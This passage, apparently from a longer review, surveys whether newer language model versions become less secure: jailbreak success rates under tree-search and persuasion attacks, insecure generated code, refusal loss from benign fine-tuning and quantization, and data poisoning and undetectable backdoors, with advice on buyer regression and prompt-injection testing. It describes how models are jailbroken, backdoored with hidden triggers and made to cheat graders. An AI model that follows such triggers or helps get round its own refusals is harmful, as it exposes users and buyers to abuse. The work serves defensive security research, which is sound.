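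Adversa AI's *We broke GPT-5.4 safety with 10 examples and 2 words* (2026) reports that an attack the company designed succeeded on none of five harmful requests with GPT-5, three with GPT-5.1, none with GPT-5.2 and three with GPT-5.4. Adversa sells security testing, so it gains if customers accept its advice to retest after every update. Five requests are too few to establish a rate, and the three that succeeded with GPT-5.1 were not the same three that succeeded with GPT-5.4. If the pattern is real, though, a customer who tested GPT-5.2 would have thought that OpenAI had fixed the vulnerability, which had returned by GPT-5.4.

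### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a report from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, is the largest of these jailbreak comparisons and covers three recent Anthropic models. Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to cybersecurity. An attacking model disguised each request, and Franco ran two families of attack at full scale against all three models. In tree search, the attacking model writes several versions of a request, reads the replies, drops the weak versions and develops the promising ones. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the request only once, adding a reason to comply.

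A fast scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attacks. Five judge models, each from a different vendor, then reviewed every flagged answer, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four judges rated the answer harmful. The first three rows of this table give the resulting success rates, and the other three help explain them.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
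| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Share of attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, replies only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, replies only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 was the most robust of the three models, and its successor, Fable 5.1, was the least. Persuasion accounted for most of the change, working on 33 requests with Fable 5 and 597 with Fable 5.1. Tree search takes far more requests and work than persuasion but did only slightly better against Fable 5.1.

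Success rates for particular kinds of request differed widely from the overall rates. Persuasion succeeded on 0.5% of requests about fraud and economic crime with Fable 5, and on 15.7% with Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 was weakest on child safety, at 10.8% for the two attacks together, and on cybersecurity, at 9.2%. Both Fable models stayed near 1% or below on cybersecurity. A company that moved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 would therefore have a model that was easier to jailbreak in general but much harder to jailbreak for help with hacking. Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation.

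Tree search succeeded on 76 child-safety requests (10.17%) with Fable 5 and on 41 (5.49%) with Fable 5.1. Franco takes this as evidence that a vendor can repair a particular weakness. But persuasion succeeded on one child-safety request with Fable 5 and on 34 with Fable 5.1. Together, the two attacks succeeded 77 times with Fable 5 and 75 times with Fable 5.1, so the increase in successful persuasion attacks nearly offset the improvement against tree search.

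Franco also tried older tricks, such as encoding a request or wrapping it in a fixed template. They worked 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5, out of almost 47,000 attempts. A test built only from such tricks could easily miss a drop in resistance to persuasion.

### Refusal rate and robustness

A model can lower its attack success rate in two ways: by replying to fewer suspicious requests, or by giving less away when it does reply. The overall rate is the product of the two:

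$$\text{success rate} = \text{share that drew a reply} \times \text{success rate among replies}$$

Under tree search, Fable 5 replied to about 52% of attempts and Fable 5.1 to about 73%, as calculated from the table. The success rate among replies rose only from 9.74% to 12.07%, so more than half of the overall increase came from Fable 5.1 replying more often. Under persuasion, Fable 5.1 also replied more often, but the success rate among replies rose almost fourteenfold, from 0.69% to 9.50%. Franco concludes that the change under persuasion was a real loss of robustness and that the change under tree search was largely an effect of refusals.

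That reading needs two qualifications. First, Franco counted only empty responses as no reply, so a written refusal counted as a reply. Some of the empty responses may have come from Anthropic's safety classifiers. If so, part of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 could come from a change in the filters rather than the weights. Second, each model replied to a different set of attempts. Fable 5 may have left the most dangerous ones unanswered, in which case the rates among replies are not directly comparable.

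The overall rate is what matters to a buyer today, because an attacker who gets an empty response has failed, whatever the reason. The rate among replies gives some idea of what might happen if the vendor loosened its filters. Customers may well ask for that, since a strict filter also blocks legitimate work.

### How firm the Fable result is

The ranking depends partly on how many of the five judges must confirm that an answer is harmful. Fable 5 came out best whether Franco required one vote or all five. Fable 5.1 came out worst when at least three votes were required, but Opus 4.8 was slightly worse when one or two were enough. One judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed only 20% of the flagged answers, while the other four confirmed between 58% and 67%, so a unanimous verdict depended mostly on Gemini. Nobody has checked a large sample of verdicts by hand, but Franco read some of the unanimous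 ones. About a fifth of the confirmed answers began with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content anyway, so a judge who read only the first line would have marked them as safe.

The main flaw in Franco's comparison is that the attacker changed between rounds. Franco first tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with attacks written by a version of Qwen3 with its safety training removed. Some months later, a similarly altered Qwen3.8 wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1. A more skilful attacker would raise the success rate even against an unchanged model. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much the change of attacker affected the results, but Franco has not done this.

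Franco argues that a better attacker should have helped both attacks about equally, whereas persuasion improved far more than tree search. But better writing could matter much more for persuasion, which gets only one attempt, than for tree search, which can recover from a clumsy start. A stronger argument is that a better attacker should not make a model look safer, yet tree search succeeded on fewer child-safety requests. However, the scoring model that steered the tree search also changed. The attacking models were close in size and came from the same family, so it is unlikely that the attacker alone turned 33 successes into 597. Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, as Franco maintains, but the eighteenfold increase does not reliably measure how much easier.

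### Security of the code that models write

A model can also weaken a buyer's security without any attacker, by writing insecure programs. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tracked this across seven model families. It covered three successive versions of each family's flagship and, where one existed, of a smaller model, for a total of 32 models. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 short programming problems in five languages, which produced 380,800 programs.

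Every problem comes with two tests. The first checks that the program does its job, and the second runs it on an input designed to exploit one particular weakness. The prompts do not mention security, much as a hurried programmer might not. From the two tests Santos de Moura and colleagues calculate a gap, which is the share of programs that work but are insecure:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{works}) - P(\text{works and is secure})$$

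Among programs written by OpenAI's flagship models, the share that worked but failed the security test fell from 30% with GPT-4o to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Almost all of that drop came with GPT-5, the version in between. This share can stay high even as a model improves. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote working programs 69% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94% of the time, but the share that was both working and secure rose by about as much, so 28% of the newer model's programs still worked but failed the security test.

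In every family, the newest flagship wrote more programs that both worked and were secure than the first one. This is the clearest long-run improvement in any of these studies, though some of it may come from training on the test problems, which were public before most of the models appeared. In three of the seven families, the middle version was significantly less likely than its predecessor to produce any secure solution in fifty tries per problem, but the next version recovered. One of those middle versions was a Qwen model specialised for programming.

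Particular weaknesses returned after earlier versions had avoided them:

- GPT-4o's working programs never failed the test for out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads memory it should not touch. Those of OpenAI's newest models sometimes did.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never wrote code with integer overflows, where a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of any of the newest models.
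- GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheaper model, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 commonest weaknesses.
- The newest flagships of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek often replaced a plain text search with a more powerful kind of pattern matching. An attacker can write a pattern that ties up the server for a very long time.

The last item shows how a more capable model can be less secure, because the newer programs do more than the old ones and leave more room for abuse. But the study tested some weaknesses with only one or two problems, so a result for a single weakness may reflect a quirk of the problem.

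Cannavale and colleagues had earlier tested GPT, Claude and Llama models on the same problems and concluded that models were getting smarter but not safer. The gap narrowed for GPT and Claude but not for Llama, whose weights are public. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that it narrowed in all five of the families with public weights that they tested, so the lack of progress was probably specific to Llama. In both studies, the gap remained in every family, and nearly all models left log files open to forged entries.

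### Where the studies agree, and what they leave out

Every study whose results are described above found at least one version that was worse than its predecessor on some measure and at least one that was better. A higher version number is therefore poor evidence that a model is more secure. It is not evidence that a model is less secure either, since GPT-4o steadily became more resistant to jailbreaks and generated code improved over two years.

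The published record probably overrepresents regressions. A finding that a new version is about as safe as the old one attracts little attention, and a company that sells testing has little reason to publish it. Fixed sets of attacks, on the other hand, can overstate improvement. Once a prompt is public, a vendor can train on it, and the next version will then score better without being more resistant to new attacks.

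None of the studies reproduces a vendor's complete service with a buyer's application on top. Franco writes that a finished product's system prompts, output filters and monitoring would lower real attack success rates. Those layers change too, and an updated model may work badly with a filter that suited the old one. *Evolving Security in LLMs* (Shang, Wei and Bai, 2025) uses four kinds of jailbreak to test whether newer versions of models, including Llama, Mistral and GPT-4, are more secure than older ones. It also evaluates three defences and the benefit of combining several. To apply this to a hosted model, a tester would have to compare the old version and its filters with the new version and its filters.

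How the buyer uses the model matters just as much. Ford and colleagues used only American English and gave each model a single message, while a real attacker can send several messages or switch languages. In the code study, 73% of the working Go programs that check a digital signature were insecure, compared with 4% of those in Python, so two companies that adopt the same new model could face very different risks.

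These studies measured how easily a user can get a model to misbehave, or how safely it writes code. Their most serious omission is prompt injection. None measured whether a new version is more likely than the old one to follow instructions hidden in an email or a web page. For a company whose assistant reads outside material and can act on it, this comparison matters most.

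## Experiments and theory on how retraining can weaken a model

Comparisons of released versions rarely show why a model got worse, because the vendor may have changed the weights, the filters and the hidden instructions at the same time. Researchers who have a model's weights can isolate the effect of retraining by changing nothing else and sending the model the same requests before and after.

### Why training for one behaviour changes others

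A language model uses largely the same weights to write a poem, refuse a request for a bomb recipe and summarise an email without obeying instructions hidden in it. This makes it harder to change one behaviour in isolation than it is in ordinary software, where a programmer can usually repair the login page without touching the code that prints invoices.

Training adjusts those weights in small steps. For each training example, the developer's software calculates a loss, $L$, which is high when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. It then calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss. Together these rates of change form the gradient, $\nabla L$, and each step moves the weights $\theta$ a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

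$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Now let $S$ measure how poorly the model refuses harmful requests. After one small step, $S$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta S \approx -\eta\,\nabla S\cdot\nabla L$$

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative, so $S$ rises and refusals get worse. If they are at right angles, a small step has almost no effect on refusals. The update depends only on $L$, so it doesn't correct damage to refusals unless the developer also includes refusals in the training data.

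### Harmless training data that weakens refusals

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights are public. The training data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5.

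One pass of training on Alpaca raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the worst score from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training on Dolly did slightly less damage to both models. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally made the damage worse. Mixing 250 safety examples into Alpaca brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate down to 21.8%, but using 1,000 did no better.

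Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. For most versions they used LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points.

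That 84 depends on the training data. In the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA versions, Dolly in 18 of 21 and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. Mathematical problems and medical exam questions mostly changed refusal rates by no more than a few points. Llama-3.1-8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After 200 training steps on Alpaca it began to plan the robbery, but after 200 steps on mathematical problems it still refused. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, in which the mathematical problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points.

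Results also varied by chance. Cao and colleagues trained each model three times on each dataset, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random choices during training. The three results differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A vendor that retrains a model twice with the same recipe could therefore get two snapshots with noticeably different security, and testing one would not show whether the other is secure.

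The training method can matter as much as the data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. They compared ordinary training of all the weights with LoRA and with ASAM, which favours weight settings where small changes have less effect. This table gives the attack success rate for plain harmful requests.

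| | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 examples | Qwen, 100 examples | Qwen, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.4% | 71.2% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 32.7% | 60.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the rates were 6.2% for Llama and 7.3% for Qwen. LoRA completely prevented the damage when fine-tuning used 100 examples, but with 5,000 examples, Llama still lost much of its resistance. A developer who tested LoRA only on a small update would have trusted it too much.

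Guo and colleagues also tested whether a few unusual examples cause the problem. They ranked Alpaca's examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful training data, and trained Llama on the 100 that resembled them least. Selecting the data this way lowered the attack success rate, but only to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

### What changes inside the model

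A model that refuses less after retraining may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may distinguish them as well as before and answer anyway. Cao and colleagues tested which of these happens using probes, which are simple formulas that predict whether a request is harmful from the numbers inside a model at one point in its calculation. They fitted the probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to its retrained versions.

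At the last token of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. But a few tokens later, at the last position before the answer begins, the separation between the two groups fell to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, and to 87% in the rest. Versions that complied with more of the harmful requests tended to have a smaller separation at this position.

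A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probes were also less accurate on requests from sources that Cao and colleagues had not used to fit them. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that harmless training makes a model forget what is harmful.

Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by taking the final layer's output from the original model, just before the first word of its answer, and putting it into the retrained one. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. But it does not show that the damage lies in the final layer. That layer's output almost completely determines the probabilities of the first word, so replacing it would restore most of the preference wherever the damage arose. In five of Cao's eight models, the change was already visible halfway through the layers.

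The repairs are better evidence that the retrained models could still recognize harmful requests. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0%. In one version of Llama, making the answer begin with "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% without any retraining. Such small interventions could hardly have helped so much if the models had lost that ability. A vendor that notices this kind of damage can probably repair it with little effort, at least for straightforward harmful requests.

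It is less clear why harmless training reaches refusals at all. In a space with billions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so by the formula for $\Delta S$, learning to summarise meetings should barely affect refusals. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that the right angle does not last. Let $g$ be the gradient at the start and $t$ the amount of training. The weights then move by approximately

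$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)\approx -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g$$

The first term describes a straight path, and the second describes a bend that arises because the gradient changes as the weights move. If the path bends towards a direction that refusals depend on, the displacement in that direction grows with $t^2$. The harm from a small displacement grows with its square, so early harm grows at least as fast as $t^4$. Doubling the amount of early training would then multiply this minimum harm by 16, which could explain why a model can seem stable for many steps and then fail quickly.

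Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable, but their proof assumes that the bend points in a harmful direction. Calculating the bend in a real model still takes too much computation. They also assume that the original model already behaves ideally, although they say weaker assumptions would be enough. Cao's results with mathematical and medical data suggest that in practice some training does very little damage.

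Their experiments tested a simpler prediction on models with 1.7 and 3 billion weights. For each retrained model, they calculated how far its weights had moved in the directions that most affect safe answers. When they trained all the weights, this score separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones, though it missed a damaging subset of Alpaca. When they used LoRA, the score showed no such clear relationship to harm. A vendor could compute the score as a warning before release, but it is too unreliable to replace tests of the model's answers.

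### Lower numerical precision

Rounding the weights to save memory also moves them, although it involves no training. The same theory gives a rough idea of the harm. For a small displacement $\Delta\theta$, it is about

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

where the matrix $F$ records how sensitive the model's safe answers are to movement in each direction. Suppose that rounding leaves each weight with an independent random error of up to half a rounding step, and let $s$ be the size of that step. The average squared error is then $s^2/12$, and the expected harm is

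$$\frac{s^2}{24}\,\operatorname{tr}(F)$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(F)$ is the sum of the sensitivities to the individual weights. Storing each weight in one bit fewer doubles the step and so quadruples the expected harm. Going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies it by about 256.

However, the starting point may be very low. Random errors mostly shift the weights in directions that have little effect on refusals, whereas training moves them in a consistent direction. By this estimate, mild rounding should rarely weaken refusals much, but severe rounding could.

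This is a calculation, not a measurement. Real rounding errors are not fully independent, and the formula fails for large displacements. The formula also describes average behaviour, whereas an attacker looks for prompts on which refusing and complying are nearly tied, where even a tiny error could change the outcome. A vendor that tests the full-precision model but serves customers a rounded copy should therefore repeat its security tests on the copy.

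### Repairs that leave or create another weakness

A vendor may retrain a model to make it safer. Guo and colleagues did this to Llama and Qwen with 256 extra safety examples, after which neither model complied with any of the harmful requests in their test. They then fine-tuned the patched models on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. After that, the patched Llama complied with 85.7% of the harmful requests, compared with 75.4% for the unpatched one. The patched models also did worse when Llama was fine-tuned on Dolly and when Qwen was fine-tuned on either dataset. The gaps across the four comparisons ranged from 4 to 10 points.

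Differences of that size may be due to chance, since each figure averages only two training runs. A larger patch of about 10,000 safety examples did better than no patch in three of the four comparisons, but even then the success rate after fine-tuning was about 60% or higher. A perfect score immediately after a security patch is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave after its next update.

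The opposite repair, teaching a model to stop refusing harmless requests, carries a more obvious risk, which is that the model may start answering harmful ones too. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) pairs harmless requests, worded so that a model at first tends to refuse them, with ordinary helpful answers. It studies when the learned change from refusing to answering carries over to harmful requests. A vendor that retrains a model because customers complain about needless refusals would have to check for the same side effect.

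A third repair, inoculation prompting, is used for training examples in which a model cheats, for instance by satisfying a grading program without doing the task. Training on such examples can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Inoculation prompting adds to each example an instruction to cheat, so that the model will cheat only when it receives that instruction.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that this remedy can turn the instruction into a trigger for misaligned answers. Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on 970 examples, of which 20% showed cheating with the added instruction and the rest were normal answers under a standard prompt. Under the standard prompt, 4.5% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, about the same as before training. The rate was 15.7% under the cheating instruction and 9.5% under a loosely similar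 instruction the model had never seen. Someone who tested only with the standard prompt would have concluded the remedy had worked.

### How far this applies to vendors' updates

Because the researchers changed only the training, these experiments show that the training weakened the refusals. They do not show how often vendors' real updates do the same damage, because the researchers usually left out precautions that a vendor would take, such as mixing safety examples into the training data and testing the result before release. In Guo's experiments, ordinary training also cut Llama's score on a general-knowledge test from 69% to 55% with 100 examples and to 28% with 5,000, losses that any vendor would notice.

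Cao and colleagues also used small models and trained them only to imitate written answers. They did not test reinforcement learning, the score-based training behind OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. The regressions measured in commercial models are consistent with the mechanisms described here, but outsiders do not know which mechanism, if any, caused them.

The experiments may also understate the problem, because they mostly measured answers to plain harmful requests. A model could keep refusing those while becoming easier to jailbreak or to hijack through instructions in an email.

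A company that fine-tunes a hosted model on its own data is much closer to the conditions of the experiments. Qi and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it this way, and the vendor's tests of the original model would not have covered the fine-tuned version.

### Updates with a mathematical certificate

A developer could restrict each update in advance instead of testing the model afterward. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a safe range for every weight. Any combination of weights within those ranges is certain to keep a chosen property, such as at least 90% accuracy on an earlier task. The developer can then train with any method and any data, and the software moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest permitted value.

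The method finds the ranges by calculating with intervals instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the input is 2, the product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The method passes these intervals through the network to get the worst possible output for each test example. It then widens the ranges as far as it can without letting the worst-case accuracy fall below the chosen floor. Since the test examples are only a sample, the guarantee includes a margin for sampling error and holds with a stated probability.

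The intervals get wider with every layer, and in a deep network they soon become too wide to prove anything useful. The software must then keep the ranges in the early layers so narrow that those layers can hardly learn. The experiments reflect this limit. One used a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits. Another, on photographs, updated only the last layer of an 18-layer network. For the tests on hate speech and product reviews, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified updates to a single layer that takes as input the numerical summaries of text produced by existing language models. The language models did not change. In principle the method applies to models of any size, but nobody has yet used it to certify the refusals of a full chat model.

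The experiments certified only average accuracy on examples like those in the test sample. An attacker does not draw prompts from that sample, so a model with a valid certificate of 99% correct refusals could still have a jailbreak that works every time.

A buyer cannot check such a certificate for a hosted model, because it has neither the weights nor the data behind their permitted ranges. An auditor with access to both could, since the check only requires comparing each new weight with its range. The buyer would still need evidence that the provider is using the certified weights to answer its requests.

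### Poisoned training data and backdoors

Retraining can weaken a model by accident, as described above, but someone who can influence the training can also weaken it on purpose, in a way that ordinary tests miss. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, each request followed by three "magic words", and on 100 safety examples in which the model refused similar requests without those words. The fine-tuned model gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of plain harmful requests, compared with 1.8% for the original model. With the magic words added, the rate was 63.3%. A buyer who tested such an update with only the plain requests would have seen little change.

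A vendor that screens each batch before use can still miss such data, as Clarke and colleagues showed. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 answers were lists of integers and contained no German. A second copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists together with 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction. That copy answered 72% of ordinary questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it mentioned other names.

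The clean lists strengthened the effect because they supplied a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the training cannot separate them, and it mostly attributes the hidden influence to the task. The clean lists show the same task without that influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues capture this in a simplified formula for the share of the trait that the model picks up:

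$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how strongly the training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With $a$ set to 50 and $c$ to 1,500, the formula gives 3% for the poisoned lists alone and 76% with the 100,000 clean lists added. These values were chosen to illustrate the pattern, so the close match to the measured 0% and 72% is not independent evidence for the formula.

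When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. The effect also needed at least about 500 poisoned lists. The experiments used two small models and mostly harmless traits, so it is unclear how easily an attacker could exploit the effect in a large commercial model. But the results suggest that an update could activate an old fault. Poisoned examples in a vendor's data could have no visible effect on one snapshot, then create a backdoor in the next because the vendor added clean data of the same kind.

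*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed more generally that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Backdoors that cannot be found by testing

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. They studied classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as a bank's program for approving loans. The attacker trains the classifier and keeps a secret key.

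Their first construction works on any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but a program can check without that key. The attacker adds such a check to the original classifier $h$:

$$\tilde h(x)=\begin{cases}-h(x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature}\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $h(x)$ is either $+1$ (approve) or $-1$ (reject). With the key, the attacker can flip the decision by altering the least significant digits of a loan application so that they form a valid signature. Anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two versions differ, and no feasible amount of computing can do that if the signature scheme is secure. Seeing some of the attacker's altered inputs does not help anyone create new ones.

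This matters for updates because the proof holds even when the tester can query both the original and the backdoored version, as a buyer does when comparing an old snapshot with a new one. The answers will match no matter how many inputs the buyer tries. The proof covers only testers who cannot look inside the model. Someone who could read the code or the weights might see the signature check.

The second construction hides a backdoor even from someone who can inspect the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. Detecting the backdoor would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, one of which is a neural network with a single hidden layer. Their proof does not extend to large language models, and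 it does not address how often anyone plants such backdoors or whether a defender could disable one without detecting it.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who can only poison the training data cannot achieve the same protection. The attacker's examples have to teach the model a hidden rule for recognising triggers. If ordinary training can learn that rule from a given number of examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it the same way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and both did no better than chance when it depended on a hard cryptographic problem.

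Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing the rule once the defender has examples of triggers, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs the weights, so the result is more useful to a vendor investigating an incident than to a buyer.

The usual objection to worries about backdoors is that the attacker needs access to the training. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list attackers who can influence the training data, supply data or add-ons for fine-tuning, tamper with model files, or work inside the company. Someone who can only send prompts can do none of this. The objection is strongest against Goldwasser's backdoors, which require control of the training itself. A vendor that wanted to harm its customers would have easier ways, since it already receives everything they send.

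The reply is weaker against poisoned data, because vendors train on text that strangers write. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 250 poisoned documents can create a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights, no matter how much clean data is in the training set. An employee could also tamper with a training run without the vendor's knowledge.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying outsourced training instead of searching the finished model for backdoors. Someone other than the trainer would supply the random numbers, and the trainer would prove that it followed the agreed procedure. The proof takes considerably more computing than the training alone, and the method works only if both sides can specify the procedure in advance.

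## Regression tests run by the buyer

A company can investigate how an update affects its own application by running a regression test, which is a fixed set of checks, on both the old and new versions, provided the vendor still offers both. Studies that use other people's prompts or small open models cannot settle this question.

For a company whose assistant reads employees' email and can send replies, the main danger is prompt injection. None of the comparisons of successive versions described above measured it. The company can measure it by sending emails that contain malicious instructions to a test mailbox and counting how often each version follows them.

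### Why one new failure is not enough

In ordinary software, one newly failing check usually means a bug. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) argued in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that hosted models need a different rule. They had five OpenAI models label online comments as toxic or harmless, using four prompts and two collections of comments. They treated every pair of models as a possible update, which gave 80 comparisons, and accuracy fell in 58.8% of them.

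Even when an update raised accuracy, it almost always made at least one correct label wrong. Across all the updates, 10.9% of individual labels went from correct to wrong. A buyer who rejected every version with a new failure would therefore almost never update. But the overall average can hide errors concentrated in one category. In one collection, toxic discussions accounted for 90% of the new errors, though they made up under half of the discussions.

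Ma and colleagues recommend testing groups of similar cases and failing a version when a group's score drops by more than a set amount. They found that OpenAI's switch from one GPT-3.5 snapshot to the next cut accuracy by 9.6% with the simplest prompt and raised it by 5.1% with a prompt that included examples. A buyer should therefore test with the prompts its application uses. The study measured accuracy on one task, so its figures are weak evidence of how often security gets worse.

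### Writing down what must not get worse

Chishti and colleagues turned this advice into a procedure for buyers. The buyer writes a "production contract", a list of required behaviours with measurable thresholds. The buyer also groups test cases by risk and scores each group separately. If any group misses its threshold, a "compatibility gate" holds the new version back for review. Their example is a coding assistant whose database code must pass more than 95% of the time, whose JSON (a structured data format) must always be valid, and whose code must never fail a security audit.

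A test of the procedure covered seven Claude models and 25 prompts, with each prompt run three to five times. Database and authentication code stayed mostly stable, while structured output varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. Three models returned empty JSON for security reasons where the older Haiku 3.5 had filled it in. The empty JSON may have been the safer answer, but it would still break a program that expected data.

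The trial shows that such tests can find differences, but it was too small to enforce the contract. Five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. Showing a pass rate above 95% takes 59 clean runs, and no number of runs can prove a failure rate of exactly zero. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition. They ran the prompts by hand and did not attack the models.

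A contract for the email assistant could allow attack success to rise by no more than one percentage point per update. Five updates that each used the full allowance would still add five points, so the buyer also needs a fixed ceiling. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) offers a way to decide which failures need one. It separates failures with a defensible price, such as a mistaken refund, from severe ones, such as disclosing sensitive personal data. Severe failures get a maximum probability that no saving elsewhere can offset.

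### Collecting the cases

In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) draws partly on experience with an assistant for clinical research staff to sort the risks into six categories: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability under change, and adversarial misuse. The email company would take most of its security cases from the privacy and adversarial categories. It could hide instructions in message bodies, attachments and calendar invitations, and use one employee's account to request another's mail. It also needs to test ordinary requests, because a version that refused everything would pass every attack test.

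Small edits to existing test inputs can produce more test cases. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) presents a free tool that adds typos, spaces or capital letters to an input and checks that the model's label stays the same. In tests of three updates to small text classifiers, the tool flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of labels that stayed the same when spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%.

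The same idea could work for chat models. If both versions refuse a request, they should still refuse it when a typo is added. But Alteron compares versions only on examples that both got right in unmodified form. A buyer who copied that rule would discard every unmodified attack that works only on the new version, so the buyer should count those attacks separately.

### Running the versions side by side

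The company sends each case to both versions with the same instructions, tools and settings. It alternates between versions within the same hours so that a temporary server fault doesn't affect only one of them. The test should go through the complete assistant, because its filters and permissions also determine whether an attack works. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, advises keeping full logs and recording the model version, provider and settings. It covers ability tests and excludes adversarial ones, but this advice applies to both.

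Before comparing versions, the buyer should run the tests twice on the old version and compare the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this "null test" in its method for detecting changes in behaviour. Any difference between the two runs comes from chance or from a fault in the test.

The opposite check uses a positive control, which is a version with a known weakness. The email company could make one by deleting the line that tells the assistant to ignore instructions found in messages. If the deletion raises attack success and the test doesn't detect the rise, the test would probably miss a regression of similar size.

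### How many attempts a test needs

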